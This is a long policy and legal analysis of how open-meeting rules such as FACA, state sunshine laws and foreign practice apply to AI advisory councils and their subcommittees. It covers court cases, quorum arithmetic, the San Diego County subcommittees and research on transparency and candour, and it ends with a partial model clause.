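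The majority has the better argument from the Act as a whole, because the Act's provisions on charters and records are written on the assumption that a committee reports to an agency. The majority also fairly pointed out that Wilkins's test would cover nearly all the subgroups agencies set up, since an agency rarely creates a group without hoping to benefit from its work. Wilkins's argument for letting EPIC gather evidence is harder to answer, because the parent committee's minutes show that it made changes but not how much the lower groups had already settled with FAA officials. EPIC might still have lost after seeing the documents, given how many changes the minutes record.

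#### The petition for rehearing

In June 2021 EPIC asked all the judges of the appeals court to reconsider the case. Its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (Butler and Davisson, 2021) argued that the decision conflicted with the court's earlier rulings and warned that it gave agencies a "legal roadmap" for avoiding scrutiny of roughly 1,000 committees with 60,000 members.

The petitioners found what looks like a mistake in the majority's account of the 1993 case on President Clinton's health care task force. Katsas wrote that the court had held a working group under that task force to be an advisory committee. But the petition quotes the 1993 judges as saying they had "insufficient material in the record" to decide what the working group was. The apparent mistake does not defeat the majority's main argument, but it weakens the support from one of the two precedents the majority relied on.

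The 1993 case also limits the subcommittee exemption. Clinton's task force consisted only of officials, so FACA did not cover it and it had no duty to deliberate in public. A working group under such a body therefore cannot justify meeting in private by claiming that the public can observe the parent's meetings. The same limit would apply to a working group of the White House's AI task force if the task force is exempt from FACA and the working group includes company staff as full members.

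EPIC's history of the drone case lists the April 2021 opinion as the last court document and does not mention a ruling on the petition. GSA kept the same subcommittee rule when it rewrote its regulations in 2025, which would be surprising if the full court had overturned the decision. The docket, No. 19-5238, is worth checking before relying on the case in a dispute.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

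A few words in a statute can matter a great deal for NAIAC's law enforcement subcommittee, which covers subjects such as bias, facial recognition, data security and legal standards. It is to advise the President "through the Committee", according to the text reproduced by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group.

Under the majority's reading in the drone case, those three words probably put the subcommittee outside FACA, as long as NAIAC deliberates on the subcommittee's advice. Wilkins might well have decided the opposite, because Congress called for the subcommittee and wanted its advice for the President. The difference matters because police use of facial recognition affects people who have no seat on the subcommittee, and they would see its recommendations only when the full committee took them up.

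In a letter dated October 28, 2022, CAIDP complained about NAIAC's compliance with FACA and asked for a formal response by November 11. It demanded that NAIAC post all the documents its members had received, give the public a meaningful chance to take part, set up the law enforcement subcommittee, and either justify hiring a contractor to write its report or have the members write it themselves.

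CAIDP records only a partial response. After the letter, NAIAC posted the public comments for its October meeting and said there were only four, but comments for the April meeting were still missing. NAIAC named the law enforcement subcommittee's members in 2023, but on August 3 of that year, well over two years after Congress had called for the subcommittee, CAIDP could still find no information about their work. All of this comes from CAIDP, the complainant, which does not describe any formal reply or legal ruling.

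CAIDP's strongest claim under FACA was its demand for documents, at least for papers that had reached the full committee. After the drone decision, CAIDP could not have used FACA to get drafts that had stayed in a working group. The delay in setting up the subcommittee was a problem under NAIAC's own statute, whatever FACA required.

The contract raises a different concern, which is that people who were not members would decide how to combine the results of private meetings into one text. In July 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that it would hire the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, without competition. The contractor was to attend meetings of the committee, its working groups and its subcommittee, turn their conclusions into an outline, and draft the report for NAIAC's approval. FACA allows committees to use contractors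 as staff. The full committee could still examine the draft properly, and its minutes can be checked to see whether it did.

NAIAC was still voting on advice in January 2025. The Secretary of Commerce cannot abolish it at will, because Congress required it by statute, but it can fall idle if nobody appoints members or calls meetings. A reader who wants to know whether its subcommittees comply with the rules today can first check GSA's public database of advisory committees to see whether NAIAC is active.

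### Spotting adoption without deliberation

A meeting agenda is the quickest place to start. A committee that plans to adopt ten subcommittee reports in a two-hour meeting has 12 minutes for each, or nine if opening remarks and public comment take half an hour. A five-minute presentation of each report would then leave four minutes for discussion, or 15 seconds for each member of a sixteen-person committee. By comparison, the Energy Department's science committee gave its Genesis Mission subcommittee ninety minutes.

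This arithmetic can only raise a suspicion. Members may have studied the reports for weeks and agreed with them, and a long session can consist entirely of slides. Changes to the text are better evidence of deliberation. The drone committee sent work back and voted on an amendment, and its minutes recorded both. If a committee adopts ten reports unanimously, with no recorded questions and no changes to the drafts, outsiders have good reason to ask where the deliberation took place.

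These are the most useful records to check:

| Record | What to look for | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent committee's charter | Whether it may have subcommittees, and who may create them | The committee's website or the Library of Congress |
| Subcommittee's terms of reference | Who receives its work, and whether it may write to the agency | The designated federal officer |
| Subcommittee's membership list | Members who do not sit on the parent committee | The agency's committee management officer, who must keep the list |
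| Agenda and meeting materials | Time for each report, and when members received the drafts | The committee's website |
| Parent committee's minutes | Questions, objections, amendments and votes | The committee's website or the agency, up to 90 days after the meeting |
| Draft and final reports | Changes made after the subcommittee finished | The agency, once the parent committee has received the draft |
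| Officials' emails with the subcommittee | Advice that reached the agency before the parent committee saw it | A FOIA request to the agency |

Emails about a subcommittee's work are the hardest records to get, and they may matter most. A subcommittee's own minutes are usually unavailable under FACA, but the official who attended its meetings may have taken notes or reported to a superior. A FOIA request to the agency can cover those documents, although the agency may withhold some of them as internal discussion. A request that names the subcommittee, the official and the weeks before the parent committee's vote is more likely to succeed than one for everything about the subject.

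### Bills to cover subcommittees

Congress could settle the dispute by amending FACA. In 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill to apply FACA to subcommittees, and in March 2019 it passed another, the Federal Advisory Committee Transparency Act, but neither became law.

In the drone case, Katsas gave the main practical objection to such a change, although he was arguing with Wilkins, not about a bill. If the Act covered every subgroup, each specialised task group two or three levels below an agency would need its own charter and a balanced membership. That is a heavy burden for five engineers with two months to check a technical question, and "balance" may mean little in a group that small.

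The objection is much weaker against a bill that would require only notice, open meetings and minutes. Before 2001, GSA's regulations imposed roughly those requirements, since subcommittees had to follow the Act but did not need a charter. GSA dropped the arrangement because it found no basis in the statute for partial coverage, but Congress could add one.

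## Counting members under state and local open-meeting laws

State open-meeting laws matter for AI because FACA does not cover councils that advise governors, state legislatures or cities. Under most of these laws, whether members may meet in private depends first on how many take part, whereas for a federal subcommittee it depends on whom the subcommittee advises.

State legislators wrote these laws largely with city councils, school boards and county commissions in mind. These bodies make binding decisions by vote and need a quorum to act, so a quorum is the smallest gathering that could use the body's power. A federal advisory committee cannot make binding decisions, which may be why Congress did not make FACA depend on the number of members present.

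A head count is easier to apply than the federal test because members can see how many of them are in a room before anyone speaks, but nobody knows in advance how carefully a parent committee will review a subcommittee's draft. However, the count does not depend on what the group is doing. In many states, three members of a seven-member council could legally write its whole report in private, but a fourth could not join them there to discuss even one paragraph.

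### Which gatherings count

In Texas, the Open Meetings Act (chapter 551 of the Government Code) applies when a quorum of a governmental body discusses business that the body supervises or controls, regardless of the setting. The Texas Attorney General's *2024 Open Meetings Handbook* cites court cases about two members of a three-person board talking in a restroom and a water board that met landowners in a member's barn. Written exchanges have counted since 2019, so four members of a seven-member council could hold an unlawful meeting by trading comments on a shared draft.

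Florida is much stricter. Section 286.011 of the Florida Statutes requires public boards to meet in public, and the state's courts apply it whenever two members of the same board discuss something on which the board will foreseeably act. Two members of an AI council therefore could not discuss a pending recommendation in private, even while driving to the meeting together.

California's Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act governs state bodies. Under section 11121 of the Government Code, it covers an advisory committee of three or more people if a state body, or one of its members, creates the committee by formal action. A state council that wants a private drafting group can therefore limit it to two people.

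Two other states cover committees by name. Section 102 of New York's Public Officers Law defines a public body to include its committees and subcommittees, so each has its own quorum, which is two for a three-member subcommittee. The Illinois Open Meetings Act (5 ILCS 120/1.02) names advisory bodies as well as committees and subcommittees, if tax money supports them. For informal gatherings, Illinois also sets a lower threshold of a majority of a quorum, which is three people for a seven-member council with a quorum of four.

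If three members of a seven-member council want to discuss its next report, whether the open-meeting law applies in each of these states depends on whether they meet on their own or the council makes them a subcommittee.

| Law | Three members get together informally | The council makes the three a subcommittee |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Private | Usually private, though courts disagree |
| Florida | Open | Open |
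| California, state bodies | Private | Open |
| California, local bodies | Private | Private if temporary, open if standing |
| New York | Private | Open |
| Illinois | Open | Open |

All of this applies only if the law covers the council. New York courts have excluded some purely advisory bodies, and Texas generally excludes such bodies.

Texas appeals courts disagree about whether a group smaller than a quorum can ever be subject to the Act. San Antonio's city council had a group of its members, fewer than a quorum, recommend municipal judges. In *Willmann v. City of San Antonio* (2003), a state appeals court held that the council did not necessarily avoid the Act by keeping the group small. There was evidence that the group made the actual decisions and the council "rubber stamped" them. In 2014, an appeals court in Fort Worth rejected the argument that a committee below a quorum was subject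 to the Act, and one in Beaumont relied on that ruling in 2019.

Whether the Act applies can also depend on who sits on the group. Dallas used a citizen panel to advise its council on candidates for the same kind of post. According to the Texas Attorney General, a court found in 2007 that the Act did not cover the panel, because it was not a committee of the council and had no power to make rules or decide cases. A Texas council may therefore be able to keep discussions private more easily if it takes advice from outsiders rather than its own members. Under FACA, including outsiders makes it harder to keep discussions private.

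### Quorum arithmetic

If a quorum is a simple majority, it takes four members on a seven-member council and eight on a 15-member council. Where the law covers only meetings of a quorum, any smaller number of members can usually meet in private.

Fewer members than a quorum can win a vote. When only eight members of a 15-member council attend, five votes carry a motion. Seven members who had agreed on a position in private would have two more votes than they needed.

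Some decisions need more than a simple majority. If two-thirds of all 15 members must agree, a proposal needs ten votes and any six members can block it.

| Members | Quorum | Largest group below a quorum | Votes that carry a motion at a bare quorum | Members who can block a two-thirds decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

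In every row, the largest group below a quorum is big enough to win a vote when attendance is low and to block a two-thirds decision whatever the attendance. Illinois addresses the first problem by setting its threshold at a majority of a quorum, which is the smallest number that can carry a motion when only a quorum is present. The exception is five-member bodies, where the threshold is the full quorum of three.

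In *State ex rel. Newspapers v. Showers* (1987), Wisconsin's supreme court held that a gathering comes under the open-meeting law if its purpose is to do the body's business and enough members are there to determine the outcome. Four members of an 11-member sewerage commission had met privately about a budget that needed a two-thirds vote, or eight votes, so those four could block it. Lawyers call a group that can block a measure a "negative quorum". On a 15-member AI council with a two-thirds rule, six members would be enough to form one.

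The Wisconsin doctrine reflects members' power over the outcome more closely than a plain quorum does, but members have to know the voting rule for each item before they discuss it. It also works poorly for councils that decide by consensus. If every member has a veto, any two members who discuss a proposal could block it, and the doctrine would lead to something like Florida's rule.

Where an open-meeting law defines a meeting by quorum, a higher quorum lets larger groups meet in private, although it also requires more members to be present before a council can act. If a 15-member council set its quorum at two-thirds, or ten members, nine could discuss council business without legally holding a meeting, even though they are a majority.

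Conroe, Texas, has five councilmen and a mayor, who votes on council business only to break a tie. Three councilmen can therefore win most votes, and the county attorney asked whether those three could discuss city business outside a public meeting. The Attorney General's opinion of February 2, 2026, reproduced in Ezel's *TX KP-0511* (2026), noted that the city's charter sets the quorum at two-thirds of all six members, or four. The Attorney General concluded that the Act does not ordinarily cover a gathering of three but, because of *Willmann*, did not approve every such gathering. The opinion is advice, which Texas courts may reject.

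### Serial meetings

Members can reach a quorum through a series of conversations that each involve too few members to make one. Suppose a seven-member council has a quorum of four. If Ana calls Ben, Ben calls Carla, and Carla calls Dev, the three calls link four members. This is called a serial meeting or a walking quorum. Small groups can also form one. If two three-person groups share a member, that person can carry each group's views to the other, linking five members.

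Members can agree on a text without speaking to each other if a chair or staff member telephones four of them in turn and tells each what the others think. For this reason, California's Brown Act, which governs local bodies, prohibits a majority from discussing business through a series of communications, directly or through intermediaries.

Groups that share a member hold a serial meeting only if their conversations concern the same business and together amount to a discussion among a quorum. If one three-person group is studying AI in schools and the other is studying police cameras, the member they share may have nothing to pass on.

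In Texas a serial meeting can be a crime. As Ezel explains, a member commits the offence by taking part in the chain while knowing that it will involve a quorum and amount to a deliberation. In the example above, Ana may be innocent if she did not know that Ben would call anyone else. Carla is more likely to be guilty if Ben told her about Ana's call before she rang Dev. That knowledge is hard to prove from telephone records, which show who spoke and when but not what they said. Saved emails and comments on a draft are better evidence.

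### San Diego County's two-member subcommittees

Under section 54952 of the Government Code, part of the Brown Act, an advisory committee may meet in private if it consists solely of members of the governing body and they are fewer than a quorum. This exemption does not cover standing committees, which are those that have continuing responsibility for a subject or a meeting schedule formally fixed by the governing body. Adding one outside expert would also end the exemption, because the committee would no longer consist solely of the body's members.

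San Diego County has five supervisors, so a quorum is three and two supervisors can form a committee that meets in private. KPBS's *Inside the debate over secret county subcommittees* describes four two-member committees that the board created between June and November 2025. The three that dealt with sewage in the Tijuana River, changes to social and behavioural health services, and the county's finances amid federal cuts did not open their meetings to the public. The fourth, which reviewed county contracts, chose to meet in public.

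The finance subcommittee, made up of the board's chair, Terra Lawson-Remer, and its vice chair, Monica Montgomery Steppe, caused the most trouble. It proposed how to spend $47.4 million in reserves, and its work also led the county to seek bids for two contracts. One was for lobbyists to negotiate changes to state law that would make it easier to raise county taxes. The county cancelled that request for bids after the office of another supervisor, Jim Desmond, complained that it had been caught off guard over the holidays. The other request led to a $320,000 contract.

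The county argued that the subcommittees were temporary and only gave advice. Nicholas Ghirelli, a lawyer whose firm usually represents government agencies, did not offer a legal opinion on them but told reporters that small groups give supervisors flexibility on complicated subjects. He pointed out that the Brown Act sets no time limit for temporary committees, and argued that the public can always comment when the proposals reach the full board.

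That last argument does not apply to contracts under $2 million, which the board doesn't have to approve, so a subcommittee could start the process that led to one without any public vote. The county said it would send board offices quarterly summaries of what subcommittees did, but its spokesperson could not say whether supervisors or the public would hear promptly about bids and contracts.

David Loy of the First Amendment Coalition, a group that campaigns for open government, argued that these were really standing committees. State guidance from 2003 describes a temporary committee as one that carries out a specific task in a short time, whereas the county deals with sewage in the Tijuana River and the cost of contracts year after year. His argument is strongest for the finance subcommittee, since every county has to balance a budget. It is weaker for the social services subcommittee,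 which was created partly to advise on carrying out one new federal law. No court has ruled on any of the subcommittees, but Lawson-Remer conceded in April 2026 that some should probably be standing committees, according to Voice of San Diego's *supervisors move to make secret meetings public* (2026).

The pairs also overlapped. Lawson-Remer sat with Montgomery Steppe on finance and with Paloma Aguirre on sewage, and Aguirre sat with Joel Anderson on contracts. Those three pairs linked four of the five supervisors, all but Desmond. Finance and contracts are related closely enough that a stray remark could have started a serial meeting, though nobody has shown that the supervisors passed views from one pair to another, and one of the pairs met in public.

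#### The vote to open them

Anderson spent the spring trying to open the subcommittees. In April the board unanimously asked its staff for options, and in May it declined to adopt any of them. On June 9 his proposed policy failed on a 2–2 vote, with Lawson-Remer absent. Montgomery Steppe, who voted against it, worried about families who had spoken to a subcommittee on juvenile justice. According to KPBS (2026), she said she had not realised until that work began that the families might face retaliation.

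The San Diego County Board of Supervisors' *Statement of Proceedings* (2026) records two proposals on June 25 to meet her concern. Anderson proposed letting a subcommittee meet confidentially on any topic for which the Brown Act would allow a closed session, provided its co-chairs explained the need to the other supervisors and to senior officials. Montgomery Steppe offered a substitute exempting subcommittees set up to address "sensitive subjects, including those related to juveniles" from the new requirements. The board adopted her version 5–0.

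Anderson won public notices, agendas, recordings and minutes for most subcommittees, and Montgomery Steppe won an exemption for "sensitive" ones. She called the result "a step in the right direction", according to KPBS's *SD County Supervisors ok transparency policy for ad-hoc subcommittee hearings* (2026). Anderson's version of the exemption would have closed individual meetings for reasons that state law already recognises. Montgomery Steppe's is much broader and exempts a whole subcommittee from the start, so a juvenile justice subcommittee could discuss its consultant's fee in private along with a family's testimony. The amendment doesn't define "sensitive" or require anyone to justify using the word.

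On its *Board of Supervisors Ad Hoc Subcommittees* page, San Diego County now promises agendas 72 hours ahead, live video, recordings within one business day and minutes within 30 days. It also promises to disclose consultants' names, contract terms and costs, which would have answered most of the questions about the finance subcommittee. The county still maintains that the Brown Act does not apply to these groups. If the county is right, residents are relying on a board policy that three supervisors could vote to change.

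### State AI councils

The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council is a good test of these rules because the law that created it does not specify whether its meetings must be open. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* gives the council seven members. The governor appoints three, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the state house appoint two each. The council studies AI regulation, advises legislators and agencies, and trains state and local officials, but it may not issue binding rules or guidance.

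It is easy to look for the council's open-meeting duties in the wrong chapter. The Open Meetings Act is chapter 551 of the Government Code, but the Texas Legislature's 2025 AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, also added a "Chapter 551" to the Business and Commerce Code, which defines terms such as "artificial intelligence system". The chapter on the council, 554, does not mention open meetings. Texas legislators have written open-meeting clauses for other advisory bodies, including a nursing committee and committees on eradicating boll weevils.

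Without such a clause, the Open Meetings Act covers the council only if it fits the Act's general definition. To fit that definition, a state-level body must be part of the executive or legislative branch, have elected or appointed members in charge, and supervise or control public business or policy. The council is attached to the state's Department of Information Resources and has appointed members, so it probably meets the first two requirements.

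It is difficult to say whether the council controls public business. A body that can only recommend usually does not, and chapter 554 expressly bars the council from overriding a state agency. But the council must run training programmes and carry out and publish a study of AI regulation, and it can hire its own executive director. These look like public business that it controls. Because the Act defines a meeting by the business under discussion, the council might have to open a session about its training programme but not one about a recommendation to the legislature.

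The council is more likely than not outside the Act when it makes recommendations. That could change if the body it advises routinely adopted its advice without question, because the Texas Attorney General considers that such a committee probably comes under the Act. The Fort Worth ruling casts some doubt on that view. The council could avoid the argument by voluntarily announcing its meetings and opening them to the public.

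If the Act applies, a quorum is four. The governor's three appointees could discuss council business in private, but they could not bring in a fourth member. The other four appointees could not meet privately as a group, because they make a quorum.

The council may also set up an advisory board of outside experts, which would resemble the Dallas citizens' panel and could probably meet in private. Private meetings matter here because one of the council's jobs is to look for regulatory capture, including undue influence by technology companies, and Chapter 554 does not prevent the council from appointing those companies' employees to the board.

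Texas also has a similarly named AI body, the Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board. In November 2025 the governor appointed eight people to it, including the chief information officer of the Texas Workforce Commission (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board*, 2025). Unless a statute addresses the point directly, whether the board's meetings must be open depends on what it controls, as with the council, and not on the word "advisory" in its name.

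Tennessee's law is more favorable to the public. Section 8-44-102 of the Tennessee Code covers bodies with authority to make decisions or recommendations to a public body. The state's AI Advisory Council includes legislators and people from Vanderbilt University, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Warner Music Nashville and a distillery. The Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *AI Advisory Council Agenda April 14 2026* (2026) describes the two-hour session as a public meeting. The Tennessee Department of Finance and Administration's *Tennessee AI Advisory Council Meeting on February 24* (2026) gave six days' notice of the previous meeting. If the council asked three of its members to draft recommendations, a resident could argue that the three were themselves a public body, since Tennessee's definition covers bodies of two or more members, including those that only make recommendations.

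## Writing a rule for advisory bodies and their subcommittees

Tennessee's law applies to a group that makes recommendations, while coverage depends on how many members take part in Texas and on whom the group advises under FACA. Anyone writing a new rule for an AI council has to choose or combine these triggers before deciding what the rule should require. The trigger matters most because none of the rule's requirements apply to a group that falls outside it.

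### The trigger

The number of members present is the easiest trigger to apply, but members can avoid it by meeting in smaller groups or by writing to each other instead.

The Government in the Sunshine Act requires the roughly 70 federal agencies headed by a board or commission to open meetings to the public when a quorum deliberates, with some exceptions. It does not apply when members vote by circulating documents, which is how many agencies do most of their business. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which recommends improvements to agency procedure, reported in 2014 that 14 of 32 surveyed agencies said they settled more than 75% of matters by written vote.

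Agencies may have voted in writing partly for efficiency. They argued that they could not work well if they had to reach every substantive decision in a full meeting, and the survey cannot show how many would have voted in writing without the Act. An advisory council has less business, so it has a weaker excuse for making decisions outside meetings. It could still do so, because fifteen people can agree on a report by editing a shared document.

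A rule that counts members can also be too strict. At a three-member agency, two members who discuss anything substantive may have held a meeting, and officials at several agencies were unsure whether the Act let members brainstorm at all.

A rule that depends on whom a group reports to, as FACA's does, spares small technical groups from having to hold public meetings. But whoever sets up a council also decides who reports to whom, as the FAA did with the Drone Advisory Committee's task groups. Copying this trigger therefore lets the agency choose whether the rule applies.

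If the rule applies to any group preparing findings, options or wording for a council's advice, splitting fifteen members into three groups of five would not exempt them. It is hard to decide where such work starts, since two members who discuss the report in a shared taxi are doing a little of it. The drafter can solve most of this problem by covering only groups that somebody asked to do the work. A request usually leaves a record, such as an email or a line in the minutes, and the people who received it know that the rule applies to them. Members who organise themselves without a request would not be covered, but including them would require a rule as strict as Florida's.

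Listing the types of group by name is a tempting shortcut, but a council can get round a list by inventing a new name.

### The duties

South Korea has made the boldest promise about small groups. In January 2026 its National AI Strategy Committee, which brings together ministers and outside experts, said it would broadcast its discussions live, including those of its subcommittees, special committees and task forces. It also planned to put records and recordings online, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). The committee decides on policy as well as debating it, so it has more power than a purely advisory body.

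By then its small groups had already done some of their most important work. The committee's action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), reports that eight subcommittees, six task forces and other groups took part in about 100 meetings in the three months after the committee launched in September 2025. The first draft of the plan came out of those meetings and an overnight debate.

It is unclear whether the small groups have since broadcast their meetings. The first broadcast under the policy was a seminar on the Genesis Mission. In February the committee announced that it would stream its second plenary meeting, according to ZDNet Korea's *국가AI전략위, 2차 전체회의 연다* (2026), but it planned a written review of a change to its operating rules. In November it approved seven task forces, including one on superintelligence that is to identify ten additions to the action plan by June 2027. OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI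 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* gives the task forces' subjects and some of their deadlines but does not mention broadcasts.

Anyone can test the promise by comparing the videos on the committee's YouTube channel with the dates those task forces met, provided the committee publishes the dates. A duty to broadcast is therefore hard to check without a duty to announce meetings.

Small groups working on AI can meet in public. In Washington State, the public affairs channel TVW has carried meetings of the state AI task force's subcommittees. TVW's *AI Task Force Ethical AI and AI Governance Subcommittee Meeting* (2025) included time for public comment on the agenda. Groups usually work on drafts in private, but in TVW's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Public Safety Subcommittee* (2025), the members had a draft recommendation to discuss on disclosing how police use AI.

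The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission opens most subcommittee meetings of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose subject is at least as technical as AI. The committee has up to 15 members, who form subcommittees to question reactor designers and the agency's staff. GSA's rules would usually let these subcommittees meet in private, because they prepare positions for the full committee to debate, but the agency announces their meetings in the Federal Register and publishes transcripts. A subcommittee can close the part of a meeting in which a designer needs to discuss proprietary data, and an AI council could do the same for a developer's unpublished test results. However, the nuclear committee has its own technical staff, which few AI councils have, and an executive order of May 2025 told the agency to cut the committee back to the minimum required by statute.

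The European Commission makes its expert groups open to scrutiny mainly by publishing documents. Under its 2016 rules, meetings are private unless the group votes, with the Commission's agreement, to open them. But a public register lists each group's members and provides its agendas, minutes and members' written submissions, except for material the Commission may withhold under EU law on access to documents. Subgroups must follow the same rules and report to the parent group. Members who sit in a personal capacity must declare their interests publicly.

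The EU's AI Act provides for a Board of national representatives, an advisory forum of companies, campaign groups and academics, and a scientific panel. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the Board and the forum form subgroups but does not itself require those subgroups to publish minutes. The Commission wrote its 2016 rules for groups that it sets up, but legislators provided for these bodies, so the place to look for such a requirement is each body's own rules of procedure. The Act does require the panel's experts to publish their interests and the forum to publish an annual report, though an annual report comes too late for people who want to comment on advice while the forum is still preparing it.

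The UK's code of practice for scientific advisory committees is guidance, so a committee that ignores it does not break the law. Under the code, committees should publish agendas, minutes and advice, keep a register of interests, and report real disagreement instead of aiming for unanimity.

A newer British body shows that advisers can give much of their advice outside formal meetings. Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, reported that the panel she chairs had met twice between March and June and was also starting to advise teams building government AI systems, including an AI tutoring programme. The panel is a pilot and includes people from industry, campaign groups and frontline public services, so it is not clearly a scientific committee under the code. It will publish a final report at the end of its term. Unless that report or the panel's minutes cover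 each project, the public will not know what advice a project team received in the spring or whether the team acted on it.

Publishing a list of members and their interests takes the least effort of these duties and gives members no reason to watch what they say. Publishing drafts and submissions takes more effort but lets outsiders see whose wording was kept, and minutes let them see what happened to the rest. Public attendance gives the fullest picture, but members object to it most because they think people will stop speaking freely.

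### Whether openness costs candour

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made that objection in 1993, when he told Congress that the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" if members of the Fed's interest-rate committee knew their half-formed ideas would soon become public. Researchers were soon able to test this prediction.

Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and members believed the staff erased the tapes. In October 1993 most of them learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later extended the policy to future meetings. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares what the 19 people then on the committee said in the four years before and after this discovery.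 The researchers used software to count statements, questions and numbers, and to sort the discussion into topics.

Greenspan was partly right. When members debated interest rates, each made 15.7% fewer statements on average and asked 29.4% fewer questions, but spoke at greater length. They also used 44.6% more numbers. Members seem to have come better prepared and argued with each other less. In the earlier part of each meeting, when they took turns describing the economy, they used 53.2% more numbers, with no clear fall in statements or questions.

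Simple before-and-after figures may mislead because the Fed began lightly editing transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interjections. So the researchers also compared newcomers with members who had 20 more years' experience at the Fed, on the theory that newcomers had more of a reputation to build. In the interest-rate debate, newcomers' questions fell by more than veterans' did, a difference equal to 52.1% of the committee's earlier average. Newcomers also became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. But they gained influence, in that Greenspan and the others became more likely to take up subjects newcomers had raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation helped at least as much as conformity hurt, though they do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

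These findings carry over fairly well to an AI council's discussions. The Fed committee rarely if ever overruled Greenspan, so it worked "rather like an advisory committee". But the public did not attend its meetings and had to wait five years for a transcript, so a live broadcast could have a much stronger effect. Fed members also wanted to look competent at setting interest rates, while a technology executive on an AI council must also consider an employer and investors, and may stick to the company's position whether or not anyone is watching.

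The Bank of England's format for interest-rate meetings suits these results. Members debate freely on the first day and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. An AI council could similarly let members test ideas in private and require them to settle their recommendations in public.

Openness might also make compromise harder. Harden and Kirkland (2020), in *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*, tested this in American state legislatures. States passed open-meeting laws in different years, and some later exempted their legislatures, so Harden and Kirkland could compare legislatures that were and weren't subject to these laws over several decades. They measured how many bills passed, how far the parties moved apart, how often members voted with their party, whether budgets were late,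 and whether spending stayed almost fixed for years and then jumped, which can be a sign of deadlock.

Harden and Kirkland found almost no effect. In the supporting material, they calculate that the largest fall in successful bills consistent with their main estimates is 107 a year for an average legislature, out of 2,147 introduced. The result for spending patterns is less certain, and two of their alternative methods showed a small shift towards deadlock.

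This evidence applies less well to advisory councils, because it counts bills, votes and budgets, whereas a council produces advice, and a panel can easily agree on bad advice. Legislators may also have kept compromising by moving their bargaining into private conversations, which the study does not measure. The study codes 13 states as exempting the legislature's subcommittees from the open-meeting law. It is still good evidence against the claim that people cannot reach agreement under such a law.

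In their later book, *The Illusion of Accountability*, the same researchers, Kirkland and Harden, link open legislatures to a larger system of organised interests. The University of Notre Dame summarises the finding in the title of its article, *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups, not citizenry*. This probably applies to AI councils too, because the people with time to watch a two-hour subcommittee meeting on model testing are likely to be company policy staff. Publishing short summaries and written drafts would help everyone else more than a video would.

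People who work under live broadcasting disagree about it. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has streamed much of his cabinet's meetings since July 2025. In October 2026 he rejected reports that some ministers were worried about the practice, according to Kang (2026), in *‘공개 국무회의라 말 못한다’는 거짓말*. Lee insisted that everyone at the meetings speaks freely, but added that a closed session follows each one. His assurance is weak evidence, because ministers are unlikely to contradict him publicly on this point. His prime minister, Han Seong-sook, accepted that people may be nervous about giving inaccurate information on camera, but argued that this makes them more careful. Han's description is close to what happened at the Fed.

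Officials at agencies under the Sunshine Act made a milder version of the same complaint. They told the researchers that the Act was frustrating and might make members less collegial, but that they could generally do their work. This evidence is entirely self-reported, unlike the evidence in the Fed study.

### Closed sessions, deadlines and remedies

A rule should say which subjects justify a closed session and require the group to close only the part that deals with them. Vague grounds, such as San Diego's exemption for "sensitive subjects," are open to abuse. Precise grounds also need oversight. ACUS's *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984) reports complaints from members of the public that agencies often closed meetings on technical legal grounds without any substantive reason. They also complained that they often lacked the papers they needed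 to follow open meetings.

A recording lets people check later whether a group had a good reason to close its meeting. ACUS's *Government in the Sunshine Act* explains that an agency must keep a full transcript or recording of most closed meetings for at least two years, and promptly release the parts that are not exempt. This is a sensible precaution when a council is discussing a developer's trade secrets. But when members are trying out ideas, the Fed's experience suggests that a recording would discourage the newest members from asking questions, and that a written summary would do less harm.

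An ACUS committee proposed a bargain along these lines in 1995. Congress would let agency members meet privately for a trial period of five to seven years, as long as they published a detailed summary of each meeting within five days. In return, members would decide important matters in open meetings instead of by written vote. ACUS shut down for a time soon afterwards, and its full membership never considered the idea, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. But it does address the weakness that the 2014 survey found in the Sunshine Act.

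The deadline for publishing drafts matters more than the deadline for minutes, because minutes come after the vote. If the council must publish a subcommittee's draft a week before voting on it, people can object in time to affect the vote. A week also matches the notice period in the Sunshine Act and in GSA's new rules.

The rule can enforce the same deadline by barring the council from voting until the draft has been public for seven days. In most cases this avoids a slow lawsuit, because the chair can see that the draft is late and has a reason to publish it quickly. Cancelling advice after the council has given it is harsher and works less well, since officials who have read a report cannot forget what it recommended. It could also throw out an urgent and correct warning because somebody posted an agenda late.

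### A model clause

Whether the clause below applies to a group depends on the work the group does. The clause lets members explore ideas in private but requires them to settle their recommendations in public. "Protected information" means information whose release would endanger security, reveal trade secrets or invade someone's privacy.

1. This rule applies to the council. It also applies to any group of two or more people whom the council, its chair or a government official asks to prepare findings, options or wording for the council's advice. The group's name and the way its members communicate make no difference. The council's own staff and contractors do not count towards the two.
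2. Within seven days of forming a group, the council must publish the group's task, its members, their employers and their financial interests in the subject.
3. The council and its groups must publish the time and agenda of each meeting at least seven days ahead. They may agree on advice or recommendations only at a meeting that the public can watch.
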